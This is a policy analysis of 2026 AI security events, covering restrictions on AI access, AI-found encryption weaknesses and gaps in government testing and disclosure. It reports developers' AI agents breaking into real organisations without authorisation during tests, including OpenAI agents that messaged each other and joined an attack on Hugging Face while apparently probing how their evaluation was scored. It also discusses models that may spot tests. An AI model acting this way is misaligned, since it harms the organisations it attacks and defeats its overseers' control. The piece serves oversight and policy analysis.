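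The hospital planner could at least work out what the answer depends on. In her invented figures, attacks cost $100 million a year if nobody uses AI, $600 million if only attackers do, and $240 million if both sides do. Suppose the hospitals depend on the restricted model and cannot replace it, and let *q* be the chance that attackers have an equally good substitute. With the restriction in place, the expected loss in millions of dollars is

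100(1 − *q*) + 600*q* = 100 + 500*q*

Without the restriction, it is 240. The restriction therefore helps only if *q* is below 28%. The experts were in effect telling the government that *q* was much higher.

But the experts also said they used other models themselves. If hospitals could switch to the attackers' substitute immediately, the expected loss under the restriction would be 100(1 − *q*) + 240*q*, which is never more than 240. The experts' argument therefore works only if defenders are slower to switch than attackers. Hospitals probably are, but someone could have tried to estimate how much slower before the directive went out.

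Nationality was also a poor way to separate defenders from attackers. The directive would have barred an IT department in Toronto that supports nurses, but not an American criminal. The framework that the White House completed in August is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contains a better test.

### Attacks by developers' own agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about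 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In another 2026 incident, a developer's agents reached an Australian government portal without authorisation.

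Most threat models would not have helped to predict the attack on Hugging Face, because they begin with a person or a state that wants to do harm. Analysts study what that actor wants, watch for signs of preparation, and consider whether fear of prison or retaliation might stop it. In this case, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen, there was no ransom to collect, and the threat of prosecution would not have deterred an agent that was trying to work out how its test was marked.

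The number of attempts also depends on how much testing a developer does. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a year in testing, 1 in 1,000 of them is accidentally connected to the internet, and in 1 in 100 of those the agent tries to enter a system without permission. That makes ten attempts a year, as many as the criminals made in the original hospital example. If the developer doubles its testing, the attempts double too, even if the extra tests are meant to make the model safer.

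Planners cannot treat the agents as independent. If the 1,200 agents had acted separately, each with a 1% chance of joining the attack, about 12 would have joined. Either each agent was very likely to join on its own, or the agents influenced one another. The messages make mutual influence plausible, and testing one agent at a time would miss it.

Break-ins by a developer's own AI agents are easier to reduce than criminal ones in at least one respect, because the developer owns the machines and can cut the connection, monitor the traffic and stop the run. But the developer can intervene only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI identified its agents as the source a week after the attack had ended, and after the victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. Until then, Hugging Face had no way of knowing whether the attack came from criminals, a foreign state or somebody's test. The same confusion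 would be much more dangerous if agents broke into a Chinese ministry's portal, so such break-ins are a likely subject for the planned US-China incident channel.

It is debatable whether these incidents count as loss of control. "Accident" is a fair description, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had identified them, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. But people cannot readily correct a system when they do not know it is doing anything wrong. Planners need to account for such incidents whatever they are called, and could build on Shanghai AI Lab's framework, which already allowed for a threat that comes from the model itself.

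The American government responded mostly out of public view. By 5 August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

### The December warning about encryption

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies, in consultation with the companies, assessed that recent advances in AI did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

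The same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The agency called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Many people took the two announcements as contradictory, although a danger can be both significant and some way off. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged, shares in cyber security companies soared, and even specialists struggled to judge how bad the news was.

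Coincidental timing made this worse, because many readers assumed that the NSA was talking about research Anthropic had published two days before the warning. That research described a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), independent cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

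Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that there had been a discovery separate from Anthropic's research. He said it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

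The evidence for how the NSA handled the matter is weaker. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that officials feared China might steal the work. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. The request is more credible because two news organisations reported it, though they may have had the same source.

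AFP took the companies' statement to mean that their tests were continuing, and quoted a line from it that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The companies attribute that view to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, so it is weak evidence of what they are doing. They also wrote, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic capabilities before release, which better supports AFP's reading.

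| Claim | Support by 6 December |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some encryption now in use | US agencies, the two companies and Britain's cyber security centre |
| The threat is not immediate and widespread | US agencies and the British government |
| The NSA asked companies to pause this research | VandeHei, and the New York Times as relayed by AFP |
| Google also reported unexpected progress | VandeHei |
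| The government rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei |
| Particular algorithms are affected | Inferences and private tips, with no official confirmation |

The warning differs from a warning about faulty software, because defenders cannot fix the problem afterwards. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation. If data must stay secret for *x* years, an organisation needs *y* years to change its encryption, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years, the organisation has a problem whenever

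*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and it needs four years to switch to new encryption. If nobody can break the old encryption for 30 years, the records are safe. If AI reduces that to 15 years, an adversary who copied the hospital's traffic in 2026 could read it in 2041, when patients still expect it to be private. Switching immediately would protect new records but not the ones already copied.

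Governments had planned for a slow change. The US dates in the table come from an executive order that Trump signed in June, as Matishak and Martin (2026) describe in *Feds*. The British dates come from CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

| Who | Target for changing over |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
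| Google's recommended deadline | 2029 |
| US high-value systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| UK highest-priority services | 2031 |
| All remaining US agency and UK systems | 2035 |

The two companies that made the discovery had planned to take several years but have now set themselves by far the shortest deadline. Their haste is probably the best public evidence of how seriously they take the finding, although software companies can change their systems faster than hospitals can, and these two have reputations to protect.

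Other developers may also repeat the discovery. The capability lag of four to seven months is based on hacking tasks and may not hold for mathematics. An attack that needs enormous computing power would also be out of reach for most criminals. Even so, a lag of 35 months, five times the seven-month figure, would end before 2030. NIST has promised a faster timetable.

Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a rushed upgrade can itself take down important systems, and fears something like the preparations for the year 2000 without the years of planning. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The NSA left some room for a slower change. It aimed its guidance mainly at classified and military networks, suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, and told operators to isolate and monitor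 systems they could not fix at once. A hospital planner could sensibly start by listing where her hospitals use the old encryption and which records will stay sensitive longest.

### Testing centred on cyber

Executive Order 14409's framework measures cyber capability, and officials had many reasons to be concerned about it in 2026. But a model can weaken encryption through skill at pure mathematics, and a simulated attack on a company network would not reveal that skill. The classified benchmarks may include cryptography, but in this case the companies say their own researchers found the problem and brought it to the government.

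The agent incidents show a different gap. A test of hacking skill would have shown that OpenAI's agents could break into a company, but not that they would do so without being asked.

Theo Bearman proposes widening the threshold to cover automated AI research and biological and other CBRN abilities. The best objection is that biological danger is hard to judge in practice. A test on a simulated network gives a clear result, because the model either takes control or does not, but in biology even the laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive. A government with 30 days to judge a model's biological danger would often be guessing, and the NSA's expertise is in codes and networks rather than biology.

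That is a good reason to give biology to another agency and allow more time for it, but not to leave it out, because a mistake there could kill more people than a mistake in any other subject.

Testing what agents do without being asked would be cheaper. Testers could put extra machines on a simulated network, tell the agents to leave them alone, and count how often the agents attack them. Good behaviour in a simulation proves little, since models may recognise the test. Attacks would be stronger evidence, because an agent that attacks forbidden machines when it may suspect it is being watched is unlikely to behave better elsewhere.

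### Too few independent testers

VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If he is right, nobody else in government can tell when the NSA has made a mistake. CAISI is far too small to check the work of an agency with tens of thousands of workers at its headquarters.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors. It suggests Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, the federal process for approving cloud services.

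The federation concedes that this would cost money as well as time. A more awkward objection is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. The centres would therefore be less independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking than of the companies. They would still be better than no check, particularly if they reported their disagreements to Congress.

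METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is another model. An organisation outside government investigated a serious incident and, about six weeks later, published specific findings, which is more than the NSA has given the public. But METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to study the agents' messages, and a company with more to hide might refuse to cooperate.

### Slow response

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a central office to collect early evidence from developers and outside researchers of AI capabilities that could seriously harm or protect the public. The office would pass important reports to groups of agencies responsible for defence, which would analyse them and respond. Everyone would use common terms to rate reports, so that engineers and officials meant the same thing by "urgent". Developers would also prepare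 response plans and get to know the relevant officials in advance.

The Treasury-led clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 could grow into something like this. The Institute's version is broader because it starts from a model's abilities, so it would include a worrying result in biology that involved no software flaw.

If Hugging Face had reported the attack to such an office on the first day, officials could have asked every large developer to check its own agents, and OpenAI might have found the answer sooner.

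It would have done less in the encryption case, where the companies say they reported promptly. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, and the public warning came in December, sooner than even the companies expected. Officials needed some of that time to check the discovery and write instructions. Meanwhile, anyone recording encrypted traffic could continue doing so.

The proposal has other weaknesses. A single store of reports about dangerous capabilities would be another tempting target for spies. If reporting were voluntary, the least careful companies would report the least, while making it compulsory would require a new law. The plan also covers only American companies, law and government, so it would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery. The hospital's own work is often the slowest part of a response. As with patching, halving the time hospitals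 need to change their systems would probably help them more than an earlier report would.

### Results that stay secret

Whitehouse said Britain had learned of the encryption discovery from its American partner through classified channels. That shows the United States shared it with at least one close ally, an improvement on September, when the White House asked developers to keep their newest models from British testers. He would not identify the affected algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and he referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery. It is unclear how much Britain knows, and there is no public account of what other allies have heard, although their banks and hospitals largely use the same encryption.

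Some companies know more than others about the NSA's advice to upgrade encryption systems. Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that eight companies endorsed the advice, including Cloudflare, whose chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. A hospital's software supplier that was not briefed has to act on his word that the matter is "a big deal".

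Soghoian criticises NIST, which sets the civilian standards, for saying very little. Its statement of 3 December named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published research. He understands that the outside experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA had flagged that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. No official has confirmed either claim, and the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken the methods it listed.

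Soghoian wants people outside the intelligence agencies to have a say in whether the government keeps a flaw secret. An existing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighs secrecy against public safety when the government itself finds a flaw. He thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It was also not designed for a discovery that belongs to two private companies.

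The government could name the affected algorithms and say how soon each needs replacing, while still withholding the method. Hospitals would benefit most, since they cannot replace everything at once and now have to guess what to replace first. The objection is that naming an algorithm tells every rival laboratory where to look, and that each extra person told might leak the secret. This objection was strong in the summer, when hardly anyone knew there was something to find. It is weaker now, because a foreign intelligence service can read the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did and has more mathematicians to test its guesses.
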